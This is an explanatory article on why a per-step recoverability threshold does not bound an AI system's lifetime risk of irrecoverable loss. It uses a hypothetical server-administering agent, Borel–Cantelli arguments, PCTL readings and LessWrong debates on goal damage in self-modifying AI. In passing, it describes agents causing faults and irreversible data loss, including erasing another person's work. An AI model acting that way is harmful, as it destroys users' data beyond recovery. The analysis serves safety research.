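# Why a per-step recoverability threshold does not bound an AI system's lifetime risk of irrecoverable loss

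## What does it mean to require that an AI system stay recoverable with probability at least q?

Recoverability is a system's ability to return to normal, safe operation after something has gone wrong. If an AI agent botches a server update, the situation is recoverable as long as somebody, or the agent itself, can restore the old configuration. It is irrecoverable if the update wiped the only copy of the customer database. Few systems can guarantee recovery every time, so a safety requirement may instead say that the probability of being able to recover must always be at least q, where q might be 0.99 or 0.999.

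Such a requirement limits the chance that any one recovery fails, which is different from limiting the chance that the system is ever lost. A system that runs with no end date can meet the requirement at every step and still be certain to end up beyond recovery eventually.

"Recoverable" has a second use in writing about AI agents. In *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, Zhang and Liu (2026) apply the idea to an agent that stops partway through a task and has to resume from a saved point. In their example, the newest saved version of a document has failed a check and an older one has passed, so the agent should go back to the older one or, if neither will do, stop and ask. They ask whether the choice of restarting point is justified. The requirement to stay recoverable with probability at least q concerns the more basic question of whether a way back exists and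 how likely it is to work.

### Guarantees with a number in them

Probabilistic requirements like this one fit a line of research called guaranteed-safe AI, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier assesses how far the system meets the specification and returns a quantitative guarantee, which may be a formal proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure. Formally, the specification assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair of a world model and a policy (the rule by which the system chooses its actions). The verifier computes or estimates that value, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted set. For a recoverability requirement,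 the value is the probability of recovery and the permitted set runs from q to 1.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model behind it. Developers may have to learn that model from data, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warn that accurate prediction alone does not make such a model safe to rely on. They give the example of a robot whose world model drops an obstacle that has gone out of view, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner takes it. For now, a recoverability requirement is also much harder to verify than to write. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists quantitative guarantees as a research aim but says that current techniques cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems.

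### States, steps and policies

A state is a description of the system and its surroundings at one moment, in as much detail as the world model includes. A step is one round of operation, which can be a single action, an operating day or an attempt at recovery. A probability "per step" is meaningful only if we specify which kind of round we mean.

A Markov chain is a random process that moves from state to state, with the probabilities for the next state depending only on the present one. How the process got there makes no difference. A chain leaves no room for choice, and a Markov decision process adds it: in each state the agent picks an action, and the state and the action together fix the probabilities for what comes next. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, a paper on keeping learning agents within safety limits, set out the link between the two. Once the policy is fixed, the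 decision process turns back into a chain, whose transition probabilities are

P_π(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy π takes action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to state s′. The formula weights each action's consequences by how often the policy takes it.

Recoverability involves both kinds of model, because the system works under one policy and may return home under another. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, apply this division to robots that learn by exploring. The robot explores under an outbound policy and, when someone recalls it, switches to a return policy that brings it back to a home state. Their standard example is a model helicopter learning to fly, which cannot right itself after a crash. They argue that requiring a certain return would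 rule out nearly everything worth doing, because there is typically a very small chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the machine. They therefore require a return with probability at least δ, a chosen value that corresponds to the threshold q. The requirement tolerates a failure probability of up to 1 − q.

### Home, lost, and the distance between them

A home state is a state of normal, safe operation to which recovery returns the system. For a helicopter on its landing pad this is plain enough. For software it takes some care, as Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, found when they tested whether the actions of AI agents could be reversed. They set three conditions for restoring a prior state exactly:

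- a full record of that state exists;
- whoever is acting can already write it back without another person's help;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime.

A backup can satisfy the first condition without satisfying the other two. For example, restoring a backup does not make people forget a message they have read.

Anyone who writes a recoverability requirement has to decide what "home" means before attaching a probability to it. In Waghmare and Sufi's database experiments, removing a table could leave the database looking exactly as it had before the agent touched it, while also erasing a row that somebody else had just added. That counts as a recovery if "home" means the original contents, but not if it means that everybody's legitimate work is intact.

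A lost state is a state from which no policy can reach a home state. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) presents simulated robot tasks built around such states, in which an object falls off the table and out of reach, a motor burns out, or one of two robot arms drops an item into a gap that neither can reach. To decide whether a state is lost, the software saves the simulation, tries recovery routines suited to the task, and then restores the saved state. If every attempt fails, it labels the state "irreversible". This test is somewhat weaker than the definition, because the search can miss a route that exists.

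Every successor of a lost state is also lost. If an action taken in a lost state could lead, with positive probability, to a state from which home was reachable, then home would be reachable from the first state too, and that state would not be lost. The lost states therefore form an absorbing set, which the system never leaves once it enters.

Between home and lost lies a scale. The recovery probability r(s) is the highest probability, over all policies, of reaching a home state from state s. It is 1 at home and 0 in a lost state. Anywhere else it satisfies

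r(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · r(s′),

which is to say that the best available action determines it, with each possible next state counted at its own recovery probability.

r(s) is a lenient measure because it assumes the best possible policy, whether or not anybody has found it, and sets no deadline. Engineers often use a stricter definition. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), for example, defines a state as recoverable only if one particular backup policy can bring the system back to a region of established safety within N time steps. More importantly for what follows, r(s) covers only one trip. The calculation stops when the system reaches home, so it excludes anything that happens on the next trip.

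### An agent that runs the servers

Suppose an AI agent administers a company's servers. On each operating day, it causes a fault with probability 0.1. After a fault, a restoration procedure runs and succeeds with probability 0.999. If it fails, the system is lost, for example because the saved copy was incomplete and writing it back destroyed what remained. The procedure succeeds or fails before the next operating day begins. The figures are invented for simplicity.

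There are three states. Normal is the home state, Fault is the state after the agent has broken something and before restoration has run, and Lost is the state of irrecoverable loss.

| From | To | Probability | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.9 | operating day |
| Normal | Fault | 0.1 | operating day |
| Fault | Normal | 0.999 | recovery attempt |
| Fault | Lost | 0.001 | recovery attempt |
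| Lost | Lost | 1 | either |

The example is a Markov chain because the agent's policy is fixed. The agent is also assumed neither to improve nor to deteriorate, so even after a year of faults, the chance of another one tomorrow is still 0.1. The only available action in Fault is to run the restoration, so the recovery probability there is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999. In Normal it is 1, because the system doesn't need to recover.

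If q is 0.999, the system meets the requirement in every state in which the agent operates. On any morning before a loss, the system is in Normal, where the recovery probability is 1. On a bad afternoon, it is in Fault, where the recovery probability is 0.999.

The system will still eventually be lost, because each operating day that begins in Normal carries a loss probability of 0.1 × 0.001, or one in ten thousand, and the system runs indefinitely. In LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains*, a state is absorbing if it is impossible to leave, and a chain is absorbing if it has at least one such state and every state has a route to one. All other states in such a chain are transient. The server example is an absorbing chain, and Normal, the state in which every working day begins, is one of its transient states.

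Moldovan and Abbeel ran into the same difficulty when they asked whether one could define safety by listing safe states and safe actions. They drew a small decision process in which two policies begin with the same action in the same state, but one is safe at a level of 0.8 and the other ends in an inescapable state with probability 1. They concluded that safety depends on how often the system visits each state as well as on which states it visits. In the server example, one visit to Fault carries a 0.001 chance of irrecoverable loss, and the requirement doesn't limit the number of visits.

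A different measure would have revealed the danger. Goodall and Belardinelli rate a state by the probability that the system, starting there and following a given policy, ever reaches an unsafe state. If Lost is the unsafe state, this probability is 1 for Normal under the agent's policy, the worst possible value, even though Normal also has the best possible recovery probability, 1.

### Why the missing end date matters

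All of this depends on the word "always", which sets no time limit. If the company planned to retire the agent after 250 operating days, the probability of losing the system by then would be a definite number well below 1, and the company could decide whether to accept it. Published methods for bounding such risks often rely on a time limit of this kind. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound over a stated number of steps, n, for a world model that may be wrong with probability at most ε per step. Moldovan and Abbeel assume a recall time. Goodall and Belardinelli can divide a total allowance equally among the steps of an episode of known length, but for endless operation they need per-step limits that add up to a finite total.

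An indefinite requirement supplies no such figure. The developer cannot use the expected life of the hardware instead unless the requirement obliges somebody to switch the system off at that point. Dalrymple and colleagues describe such an arrangement, in which the operator deploys the system for a finite period and the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode if it does not pass verification again at the end. Such an end date is part of the safety case, and somebody has to enforce it.

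Resets are another way to keep the number of steps finite. Shaik and Venkataraman compared robots that are reset at regular intervals with robots that are never reset. The outside reset puts a fallen object back on the table, so each run starts afresh. But nobody can restore a company's only records once they are lost. Giving the server agent a new contract every January would restart the count of steps without reducing the risk of permanent loss.

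No server runs forever, and the argument does not require one to. When the end date is unknown, a guarantee about the risk of loss has to hold for any date, whether after 100 operating days or after 100,000. The probability that the system has been lost by day n never falls as n grows, and it approaches the lifetime loss probability, which is the probability that the system ever enters a lost state. A ceiling that holds for every possible end date is therefore also a ceiling on the lifetime loss probability. Assuming a fixed chance of retirement at each step, much as Moldovan and Abbeel do with their recall time, would again give a risk below 1. But the guarantee would then depend on that assumption, which is not part of the requirement to stay recoverable with probability at least q.

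## Why does a constant per-step threshold let the risk of loss grow towards certainty?

To be still running after n steps, a system has to avoid loss at the first step, then at the second, and so on up to the nth. Let h_t be the per-step loss probability, meaning the probability of entering a lost state at step t, given that no loss has happened before. The chance of getting safely through step t is 1 − h_t, and the probability S_n of getting through all n steps is the product

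S_n = (1 − h_1) · (1 − h_2) · … · (1 − h_n).

This formula holds even if the steps are not independent, because each h_t is a probability given that every earlier step went well. For example, h_101 will be lower than h_1 if a hundred good steps are evidence that the agent is reliable, but it may be higher if the backup equipment is wearing out.

In the server example, every operating day that begins in Normal carries the same loss probability, h = 0.0001, so S_n is 0.9999^n. A company that retires the agent after 250 operating days runs a risk of about 2.5%. If the agent works every day of the year, the risk is about 31% after ten years, 84% after fifty and 97% after a hundred. As the agent keeps running, the risk approaches 100% without ever reaching it.

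The average time to loss is 1/h, or 10,000 operating days, which is a little over 27 years. The median is shorter, at about 19 years, because 0.9999^n falls to one half at n ≈ 6,931 days. A minority of systems run for many decades by chance, which raises the average.

Both figures stay the same however long the agent has already run without a loss, because the example assumes that the agent neither improves nor deteriorates. After 19 years without a loss, its median time to a loss is still another 6,931 days.

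Now suppose the supplier runs 1,000 copies of the agent, one per customer, and the copies fail independently. The probability that all of them get through a given day without a loss is 0.9999^1000, or about 0.905, and the median time to the first loss is about 7 days. The median for each customer is still 19 years, so it matters whether a safety target applies to one agent or to the whole fleet.

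### From a product to a sum

When the per-step loss probabilities vary, it is easier to work with their sum than with the product. The step from one to the other uses the inequality

1 − x ≤ exp(−x).

On a graph, 1 − x is a straight line that touches the curve exp(−x) at x = 0. The curve bends upwards, so the line lies below it everywhere else. Applying the inequality to every factor in the product gives

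S_n ≤ exp(−(h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n)).

The chance that the system has been lost is therefore at least 50% once the per-step loss probabilities add up to 0.7, and at least 99% once they add up to 4.7. If the sum grows without limit, S_n approaches 0 and the lifetime loss probability is 1. This happens with any constant positive h, however small, because the sum after n steps is n · h.

The sum of all the h_t is also an upper bound on the lifetime probability of loss. To be lost at step t, a system must survive the earlier steps and then fail at step t, which has probability S_(t−1) · h_t. This is at most h_t, so adding over all steps gives the bound. If the h_t add up to 0.05, the system has at most a 5% chance of ever being lost. If their sum is finite and no single step is certain to end in loss, the system has some chance of surviving forever.

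Making a constant per-step loss probability smaller buys time in proportion:

| Per-step loss probability | Steps to a 50% chance of loss | If a step is an operating day | If a step is an action, at one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 69 days | 69 minutes |
| 0.001 | 693 | 1.9 years | 11.6 hours |
| 0.0001 | 6,931 | 19 years | 4.8 days |
| 0.000001 | 693,147 | about 1,900 years | about 16 months |

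A one-in-a-million chance of irrecoverable loss per action is nearly negligible if the action happens once a day, but an agent that acts every minute around the clock reaches a 50% chance of such a loss within a year and a half.

The choice of step does not affect the risk, provided that the probability is given for that same step. In the server example, we can count recovery attempts instead of days. Each attempt fails with probability 0.001, so the median time to loss is 693 attempts. Faults occur on one day in ten, so 693 attempts take about 6,930 days, the same 19 years as before. If a developer cuts the failure probability per attempt to a tenth but the agent starts causing ten times as many faults, the median stays at 19 years.

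### What the threshold permits and what actually happens

A system that meets a threshold of 0.999 will not necessarily be lost. The threshold permits a failure probability of up to 0.001 at each recovery attempt, but the system's actual failure probability can be lower.

A company whose restoration procedure never fails meets the threshold and has a lifetime loss probability of 0. Another company's agent causes 30 faults early in its deployment and none afterwards. Even if each recovery has the highest failure probability the threshold allows, the lifetime loss probability is about 3%. The server agent also meets the threshold, but its lifetime loss probability is 1 because its faults never stop and its recoveries never become more reliable.

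Loss is certain only if the actual per-step loss probabilities add up to infinity. This can happen if they never fall below some fixed positive number, as in the server example. A threshold sets only an upper bound on the loss probability per attempt, so proving that loss is certain also requires something like a lower bound.

A critic of such a requirement therefore cannot cite a certificate showing a recovery probability of at least 0.999 at every step as evidence that the system will eventually suffer an irrecoverable loss. But the certificate is compatible with any lifetime loss probability from 0 to 1, so a regulator cannot use it to determine whether the lifetime risk is below a limit such as 5%.

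### The Borel–Cantelli lemmas

The general mathematics of adding up infinitely many small probabilities goes back to Émile Borel and Francesco Paolo Cantelli in the early twentieth century. Take an endless sequence of events E_1, E_2, E_3 and so on, where E_n might be "recovery attempt n fails". Two results, known as the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, concern whether infinitely many of these events occur:

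- First lemma: if the probabilities P(E_n) add up to a finite number, the probability that infinitely many of the events occur is 0.
- Second lemma: if the probabilities add up to infinity and the events are independent, the probability that infinitely many of them occur is 1.

The first lemma does not require the events to be independent. But it guarantees only that finitely many events occur, and a single irrecoverable loss is already too many. To keep a system safe, the sum of the probabilities therefore has to be small as well as finite. Suppose, for example, that event n has probability 1/n². These probabilities add up to about 1.645, so only finitely many of the events occur, but the first has probability 1/1² = 1 and is certain to occur.

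The second lemma covers the server example, with a small adjustment. The system can be lost only once, so we imagine a random draw every day, even after the loss. Each draw has probability 0.0001 of marking that day as one that would destroy a working system. The draws are independent and the probabilities of a mark add up to infinity, so infinitely many days are marked. The system is lost on the first marked day.

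### One hidden coin

The second lemma fails without independence. Suppose the company made its saved copy once, before the agent started work, and the copy had a 0.001 chance of being corrupt. If the copy is sound, every restoration will work and do no damage. If it is corrupt, the first restoration will destroy the system. Which of these will happen was settled when the copy was made, but nobody has checked the copy to find out.

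Judged from the first day, every restoration has a 0.001 chance of using a corrupt copy, so over an unlimited number of restorations the probabilities add up to infinity. But the lifetime probability of loss is only 0.001, because every restoration depends on the same copy. Once the first restoration succeeds, the company knows that the copy is sound, and later attempts add no risk. If each recovery attempt is a step in the product formula, h_1 is 0.001 and every later h_t is 0.

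The three-state chain in the server example cannot represent this situation, because its states do not record the condition of the copy. It treats each restoration as independent of the others. Whether that is accurate depends on why restorations fail. Disk errors that strike at random during the write are independent across attempts, but a mistake in the restoration script may determine the outcome of every attempt.

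Real systems may well fall in between. Suppose half of all restoration procedures never fail, the other half fail with probability 0.002 at each attempt, and the company does not know which kind it has. Its chance of failure at the first attempt is 0.001. After 1,000 successes, the probability that it has the unreliable kind falls from 0.5 to about 0.12, and the chance that the next attempt fails falls to about 0.00024. The lifetime loss probability is still 0.5, because the unreliable procedure fails eventually and the reliable one never does. Two companies can therefore face the same 0.001 risk at their first recovery but have lifetime loss probabilities of 0.001 and 0.5.

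A conditional version of the lemma, which mathematicians also call Lévy's extension, handles all of these cases. It replaces P(E_n) with P(E_n | past), the probability of event n given everything that has happened before it. With probability 1, infinitely many of the events occur if and only if

P(E_1) + P(E_2 | past) + P(E_3 | past) + … = ∞.

Independence isn't necessary, because the conditional probabilities already take the system's history into account. Irrecoverable loss can happen only once, so infinitely many losses are impossible, and the probability that a system survives forever while its conditional loss probabilities add up to infinity is therefore zero. If an analyst can show that a working system faces at least a 0.0001 chance of loss every day, whatever its history, then eventual loss is certain even if the days influence one another. In the hidden-coin case the analyst can't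 show this, because a single successful restoration lowers the conditional probability to 0.

### The argument about a billion self-modifications

An early form of this argument in AI safety concerned systems that rewrite their own code. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worried that each rewrite might damage the system's goals. Here a step is one self-modification, and the loss is a lasting, unintended change to those goals. He argued on the online forum LessWrong that if each self-modification carries a conditionally independent chance of such damage, the chances will sum to about 1 over a billion modifications. By conditionally independent, he meant that each modification carries a new risk even when all the earlier ones have gone well, much like a per-step loss probability that never falls below a fixed minimum above zero.

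The chance of at least one failure over a billion modifications depends on the risk each one carries. If that risk is one in a hundred million, the chance is above 99.99%. If it is one in a billion, the probabilities sum to 1, but the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. One person in the discussion imagined an AI system that accepts a risk of one in ten billion each time to save computing power, and took this to be fatal. Over a billion modifications, the chance of failure would be less than 10%, and it would become nearly certain only if the modifications continued far beyond a billion.

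Yudkowsky stated the idea more carefully in his 2013 post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. He wrote that self-modifications should not each add a significant, conditionally independent probability of catastrophe. He concluded that statistical testing is unsuitable for changes that could affect how a system represents or interprets its goals. A mathematical proof, by contrast, is as strong as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, the billionth proof is no riskier than the first.

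Proofs would replace a billion independent risks with mostly one shared risk, that the axioms are false. That risk may still be large, and Yudkowsky did not claim absolute safety. He also limited the argument to the early stages of self-modification, reasoning that a computer chip is a highly deterministic environment in which proofs about code can hold.

The draft dealt with a difficulty in this plan. A system that builds close copies of itself needs grounds for trusting them. According to *tiling agents*, a LessWrong reference entry, a deterministic logical system could trust its copies if it proved that whatever they conclude will be true, but Löb's theorem is an obstacle to such a proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around it and left open the case that matters for most practical systems, that of agents that reason with probabilities.

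### Could the failure chances fall fast enough?

In the discussion beneath *Tiling Agents*, one participant pointed out that the chance of failure at each stage does not have to be infinitesimal, giving the example of chances of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, which total less than 2%. The sum is about 1.1%.

Another participant asked how the chances could drop if they were statistically independent. This person allowed that they might if humanity or lesser AI systems solved many problems for the self-modifying system over a long period, but that much help and that much time both seemed implausible. It also seemed absurd that anyone could know enough about either to justify such probabilities. The first participant replied that an AI system's goals might become more stable by default, much as China's economy stagnated for a long time and now grows fairly dependably.

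Independent events can have any probabilities, including rapidly shrinking ones, so independence is not the obstacle. The stronger part of the objection is the demand for a mechanism, and the example of the Chinese economy doesn't include one. Growth that has become more dependable can still fail in some years, and if the chance of failure settles at a low but positive level, eventual loss is as certain as before. The per-step risk has to keep falling, and how fast it must fall is a question about schedules of per-step limits.

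In a separate LessWrong exchange, a critic did propose a mechanism. The critic argued that the fourth or tenth generation of the system might find a flaw that the original designers missed, so it is wrong to assume that the flaw will survive a billion modifications. Another participant replied that a flaw in the code that decides on modifications may prevent its own discovery, for example by causing the system to label bugs wrongly, and could introduce further bugs. The critic conceded that success was not inevitable and maintained only that near-certain failure did not follow. The critic was right on that narrower point. If a flaw might be repaired, a small initial risk does not imply certain failure, although the possibility of repair does not show that it will happen.

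Another contributor to these debates considered a person making billions of small changes to their own mind using careful but imperfect reasoning. Either the changes would eventually go badly wrong, or the person would work out how much confidence each one required and stop long before a billion. Stopping limits the number of steps, which keeps the sum finite. A system that has to operate indefinitely cannot stop in this way unless it can keep operating without taking further risky steps.

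### Could the failures be tied together?

One participant thought that the modifications could not be independent. Either the system has a flaw that regularly spoils its modifications or it doesn't, so ten good modifications are evidence that it doesn't. This reasoning has the same weakness as in the example of the two restoration procedures. As the participant acknowledged, a short run of good modifications is only weak evidence against a flaw that rarely spoils one.

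A participant the others called Jacob proposed building in the dependence deliberately. He doubted that an AI system would need, or could provide, proofs that its modifications were safe. He would first try a martingale, a random quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. A step away from failure would balance, in probability, any step towards it. Wei Dai asked which quantity he had in mind.

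Benja Fallenstein gave the example of a civilisation that controls a share X of the universe's resources, between 0 and 1, and can never recover if X falls to 0. If it follows a strategy under which its expected future share is never below its present one, its chance of survival has a lower bound. X can't exceed 1, so the expected share at any later time is at most the probability that the civilisation still exists then, and that probability is therefore at least the share it holds now. A civilisation with 90% of the resources has at least a 90% chance of lasting forever, even if it takes some risk at every step.

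Fallenstein was not persuaded that this solved anything, because the condition seemed to restate the aim, a positive probability of never failing, without explaining how to achieve it. The product formula supports that complaint. If a civilisation faces at least a 0.0001 chance of ruin in every period, its survival probability goes to 0, so no strategy can satisfy Fallenstein's condition from any positive starting share. Proving that a strategy satisfies the condition therefore includes proving that the risk has no fixed floor.

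Jacob agreed that martingales might in some sense be a rephrasing, but thought they were useful because they suggest a rule for action. A system could take a risk only when it expects to learn something that reduces future risks by enough to compensate. One would define a single quantity that combines the present danger with what the system still doesn't know, and forbid any action that raises the expected value of that quantity. This is close to a lifetime risk budget.

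Another participant, who was working on logical proofs about successor systems, could not see where the underlying statistical guarantees would come from. They argued that testing could not supply these guarantees unless the test cases and the later cases were independent draws from the same distribution, because any change of context would break them. Jacob replied that he was not sure how to interpret the remark about testing. Someone pointed out in a separate comment that not all statistical tests need that assumption. This is true in general, but it does not settle which test would work for an AI system that changes itself between trials.

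## Which readings of "always recoverable with probability at least q" bound the lifetime risk?

The phrase "always recoverable with probability at least q" is ambiguous. It may mean that at every moment the system has a probability of at least q of recovering, or that the system has a probability of at least q of staying recoverable for its whole life. Engineers who verify probabilistic systems can write such requirements in a formal language that requires them to choose one meaning, and that choice determines whether the requirement limits the lifetime probability of loss.

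### Probabilistic computation tree logic

The language is probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL. It describes Markov chains whose states carry labels such as "home" or "Lost". Ramponi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009), in *On the Connections Between PCTL and Dynamic Programming*, distinguish two kinds of formula. A state formula is true or false in a particular state. A path formula is true or false of an entire run of the system, from now on without end. Three path operators matter here:

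- X home ("next"): the system is home after one more step.
- F home ("eventually"): the system is home now or at some later step.
- G home ("always"): the system is home now and at every later step.

The operator P≥q[·] turns a path formula into a state formula. P≥q[F home] is true in a state if runs that start there reach home with probability at least q. In the server example, nine days in ten pass without a fault, so P≥0.9[X home] is true in Normal and P≥0.95[X home] is false.

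Ramponi and colleagues point out that a randomly disturbed system that runs forever will, in general, almost surely leave any bounded region eventually, so its designers need a strategy for bringing it back. They show that such recovery strategies are special cases of PCTL formulas.

Since P≥q[F home] is a state formula, it can stand inside another formula, just as a label can. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes*, evaluate such nested formulas from the inside out. For P≥1[G P≥0.999[F home]] in the server example, the calculation runs as follows:

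1. Find the probability of F home from each state. It is 1 from Normal, 0.999 from Fault and 0 from Lost.
2. Compare each value with 0.999. Normal and Fault pass, and Lost fails.
3. Find the probability that a run from Normal stays among the passing states forever, and compare it with 1.

The second stage replaces each probability with a pass or a fail. Fault, at 0.999, and Normal, at 1, both pass, and the third stage uses only these results. This is why a threshold inside "always" does not give a probability for the whole run.

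The comparison in the second stage can also be inconclusive. Tkachev and Abate study systems whose probabilities can only be computed to within some error δ, so they keep one list of states that certainly pass and another of states that may pass. The Fault state's true value is exactly 0.999, so if q is also 0.999, an estimate accurate to within 0.0001 will normally put Fault only on the list of states that may pass.

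Four readings of the requirement give four different ceilings on the lifetime loss probability:

| Reading | Requirement | Server agent, q = 0.999 | Ceiling on lifetime loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | P≥1[G P≥q[F home]] | fails | 0, for any q above 0 |
| While operating | P≥1[G (not Lost → P≥q[F home])] | passes | none |
| Date by date | at each date, not lost with probability at least q | fails on day 11 | 1 − q |
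| Whole life | P≥1−ε[G not Lost] | fails for any ε below 1 | ε |

All four treat the system as a Markov chain, with the agent's policy already fixed.

### Every state on every run

The strict reading requires that, with probability 1, every state the system visits has a recovery probability of at least q. *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL* (Bordais, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues, 2022) contains a closely related formula. It requires that, along all possible runs, the probability of reaching a good state within 5 steps is always at least 0.95.

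The server agent fails the strict reading for every q above 0 because it can reach Lost, where the recovery probability is 0. It would still fail if a company lowered its threshold from 0.999 to 0.01. More generally, any system on a Markov chain that satisfies the strict reading for some positive q gets home with probability 1.

The proof uses Lévy's zero–one law. Any event that depends on the whole run has a probability after each step, given everything that has happened so far. By this law, with probability 1, these probabilities tend to 1 if the event occurs and to 0 if it does not. *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* (2015) describes the law as a formal version of the intuition that "things need to get (nearly) decided, eventually".

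Suppose that a system satisfies the strict reading for some q above 0. For any step m, let E be the event that the system is home at step m or later. At every step from m onwards, the probability of E, given the history, is at least q. If the system has already been home at step m or later, this probability is 1. Otherwise, the system is in a state from which it gets home with probability at least q. By Lévy's law, the probabilities must tend to 0 or 1. They never fall below q, so they tend to 1, and E occurs with probability 1. This holds for every m, so the system returns home infinitely often with probability 1.

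Every reachable state must also have a recovery probability of 1. If one had a lower probability, the system would have some chance of reaching it and never recovering, which the proof rules out. The strict reading therefore imposes the same requirement with q = 0.01 as with q = 1.

The strict reading turns a 1% chance of recovery into a certainty because it guarantees that chance again after every failure. If the chance of recovering eventually is at least 0.01, there is some number of steps within which it is at least 0.005. If the system has not recovered by then, it is in another state with the same guarantee, so it gets another try. The probability of 1,000 failed tries in a row is at most 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%, and it approaches zero as the number of tries grows. The same multiplication makes loss certain under a constant per-step risk.

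Biologists use the same argument. *A dynamical trichotomy for structured populations experiencing positive density-dependence in stochastic environments* (2017) applies it to populations in a randomly changing environment. From any starting point, the probability that the population becomes very large or very small is greater than some fixed γ, and from there a particular outcome has probability at least 1 − δ. The outcome therefore has probability at least (1 − δ)γ at every moment, so by Lévy's law it occurs with probability 1.

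When recovery has a deadline, q determines how strong the guarantee on recovery time is. Under the formula of Bordais and colleagues, which sets q at 0.95, the chance of not having reached a good state is at most 5% after 5 steps, 0.25% after 10 and 0.0125% after 15. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would still be certain to reach a good state, but the guarantee on the waiting time would be much weaker. The lifetime loss probability is 0 with either threshold.

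The strict reading therefore does bound the lifetime risk, but it requires return to be guaranteed, which Moldovan and Abbeel rejected as too restrictive for most environments. Under this reading, setting q to 0.999 does not allow the occasional failed recovery that a designer might intend it to.

### Checked only while the system is operating

A natural way to relax the strict reading is to exempt lost states. The requirement becomes

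P≥1[G (not Lost → P≥q[F home])],

where the arrow means "if … then". Whenever the system is not lost, its recovery probability must be at least q. Nothing applies after a loss.

This reading roughly describes what a company gets if it checks the agent every morning and after every fault, because it checks only systems that are still working. The server agent passes with q = 0.999, even though its lifetime loss probability is 1 by the product formula. The compounding result applies to this reading.

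Lévy's law does not give a bound on this reading. The proof for the strict reading needs the chance of getting home to stay above q along the entire run, but here the chance may drop to 0 once the system is lost. For the server agent, the probability of getting home once is never below 0.999 before a loss, but the probability of getting home infinitely often is 0, even in Normal. *Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2020) notes that if an event does not depend on any finite opening stretch of the run, its probability given the history depends only on the present state. Getting home infinitely often is such an event, so its probability in Normal is still 0 after twenty years without a loss.

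The reading also has a loophole. "Eventually home" includes the present moment, so P≥q[F home] is automatically true in a home state. For example, a system with two states, Home and Lost, that starts in Home and moves to Lost with probability 1 on its first step satisfies the requirement even with q = 1, because the recovery probability in Home is 1 and the requirement does not apply in Lost.

Bertrand, Fearnley and Schewe (2012) warn about this sort of error, using the example of a specification for a network that may go down and then recover. If the specification contains a mistake, a network that goes down again as soon as service returns may satisfy it without doing most of what the designer wanted. An ordinary checking program will not reveal the mistake, because it only confirms that the faulty system meets the faulty specification. They propose searching for very small systems that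 satisfy a formula, so that the designer can inspect one and see what the formula allows. The two-state system above is small enough for such a search to find.

Adding the "next" operator closes the loophole. If the inner formula is P≥q[X F home], the system must have probability at least q of being home at some point after the present step. The two-state system fails because that probability is 0. In the server example, the value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.9999 in Normal and still 0.999 in Fault, so the agent passes. The repaired formula limits the probability of entering a lost state to at most 1 − q at each step, but the system can still be certain to end up in one eventually.

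Bertrand and colleagues use another formula to show that a specification can force awkward probabilities on a system, and it also illustrates this point. It describes a system that moves in a circle through states 1, 2 and 3 and may at any step fall into state 0, which it never leaves. From each state in the circle, the probability of getting two places further along must be exactly one half. A system can meet this requirement in every state of the circle while it remains there, but it has only a one-half chance of lasting any two steps, so its chance of still being in the circle after 20 steps is about 0.1%.

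### Judged in advance, date by date

The while-operating reading does not bound the lifetime risk, because its condition "not Lost" means that each check assumes the system has survived so far. Under the date-by-date reading, the company instead asks, before the agent starts work, how likely the system is to still be recoverable on a given date. This probability must be at least q for every date.

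Standard PCTL has no single formula for this. Bordais and colleagues use an extension with an operator for "in exactly t steps", which allows a separate requirement for each t. If a step is one operating day, the probability that the server agent is not lost at the end of day t is 0.9999^t. That is 0.99900 after 10 days and 0.99890 after 11, so with q = 0.999 the agent meets the requirement through day 10 and violates it on day 11.

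Nothing has to go wrong on day 11. The agent will probably be working normally that evening, with a recovery probability of 1, but a larger proportion of all possible runs will have ended in loss by then.

If loss is permanent, the date-by-date reading caps the lifetime loss probability at 1 − q. A system lost on day 10 is still lost on day 11, so the probability that it is lost on a given date includes all earlier losses. As before, a limit that holds for every date also holds for the lifetime.

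Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety belongs to this family, though it covers only one date. Their safety level δ is a lower limit on the expected probability of returning home from wherever the system is at the recall time. That expectation can't exceed the probability of not being lost, so if it is at least q at every date, the lifetime risk is at most 1 − q. They informally describe the definition as a guarantee that holds if somebody stops the policy "at any time", but the formal version refers to one recall time with a stated distribution. The safety level depends heavily on that distribution. If the chance of recall is 1% per operating day, the server agent is safe at a level of about 0.990. If it is 0.1% per day, the level is about 0.909. The agent reaches 0.999 only if the average time to recall is about ten days or less.

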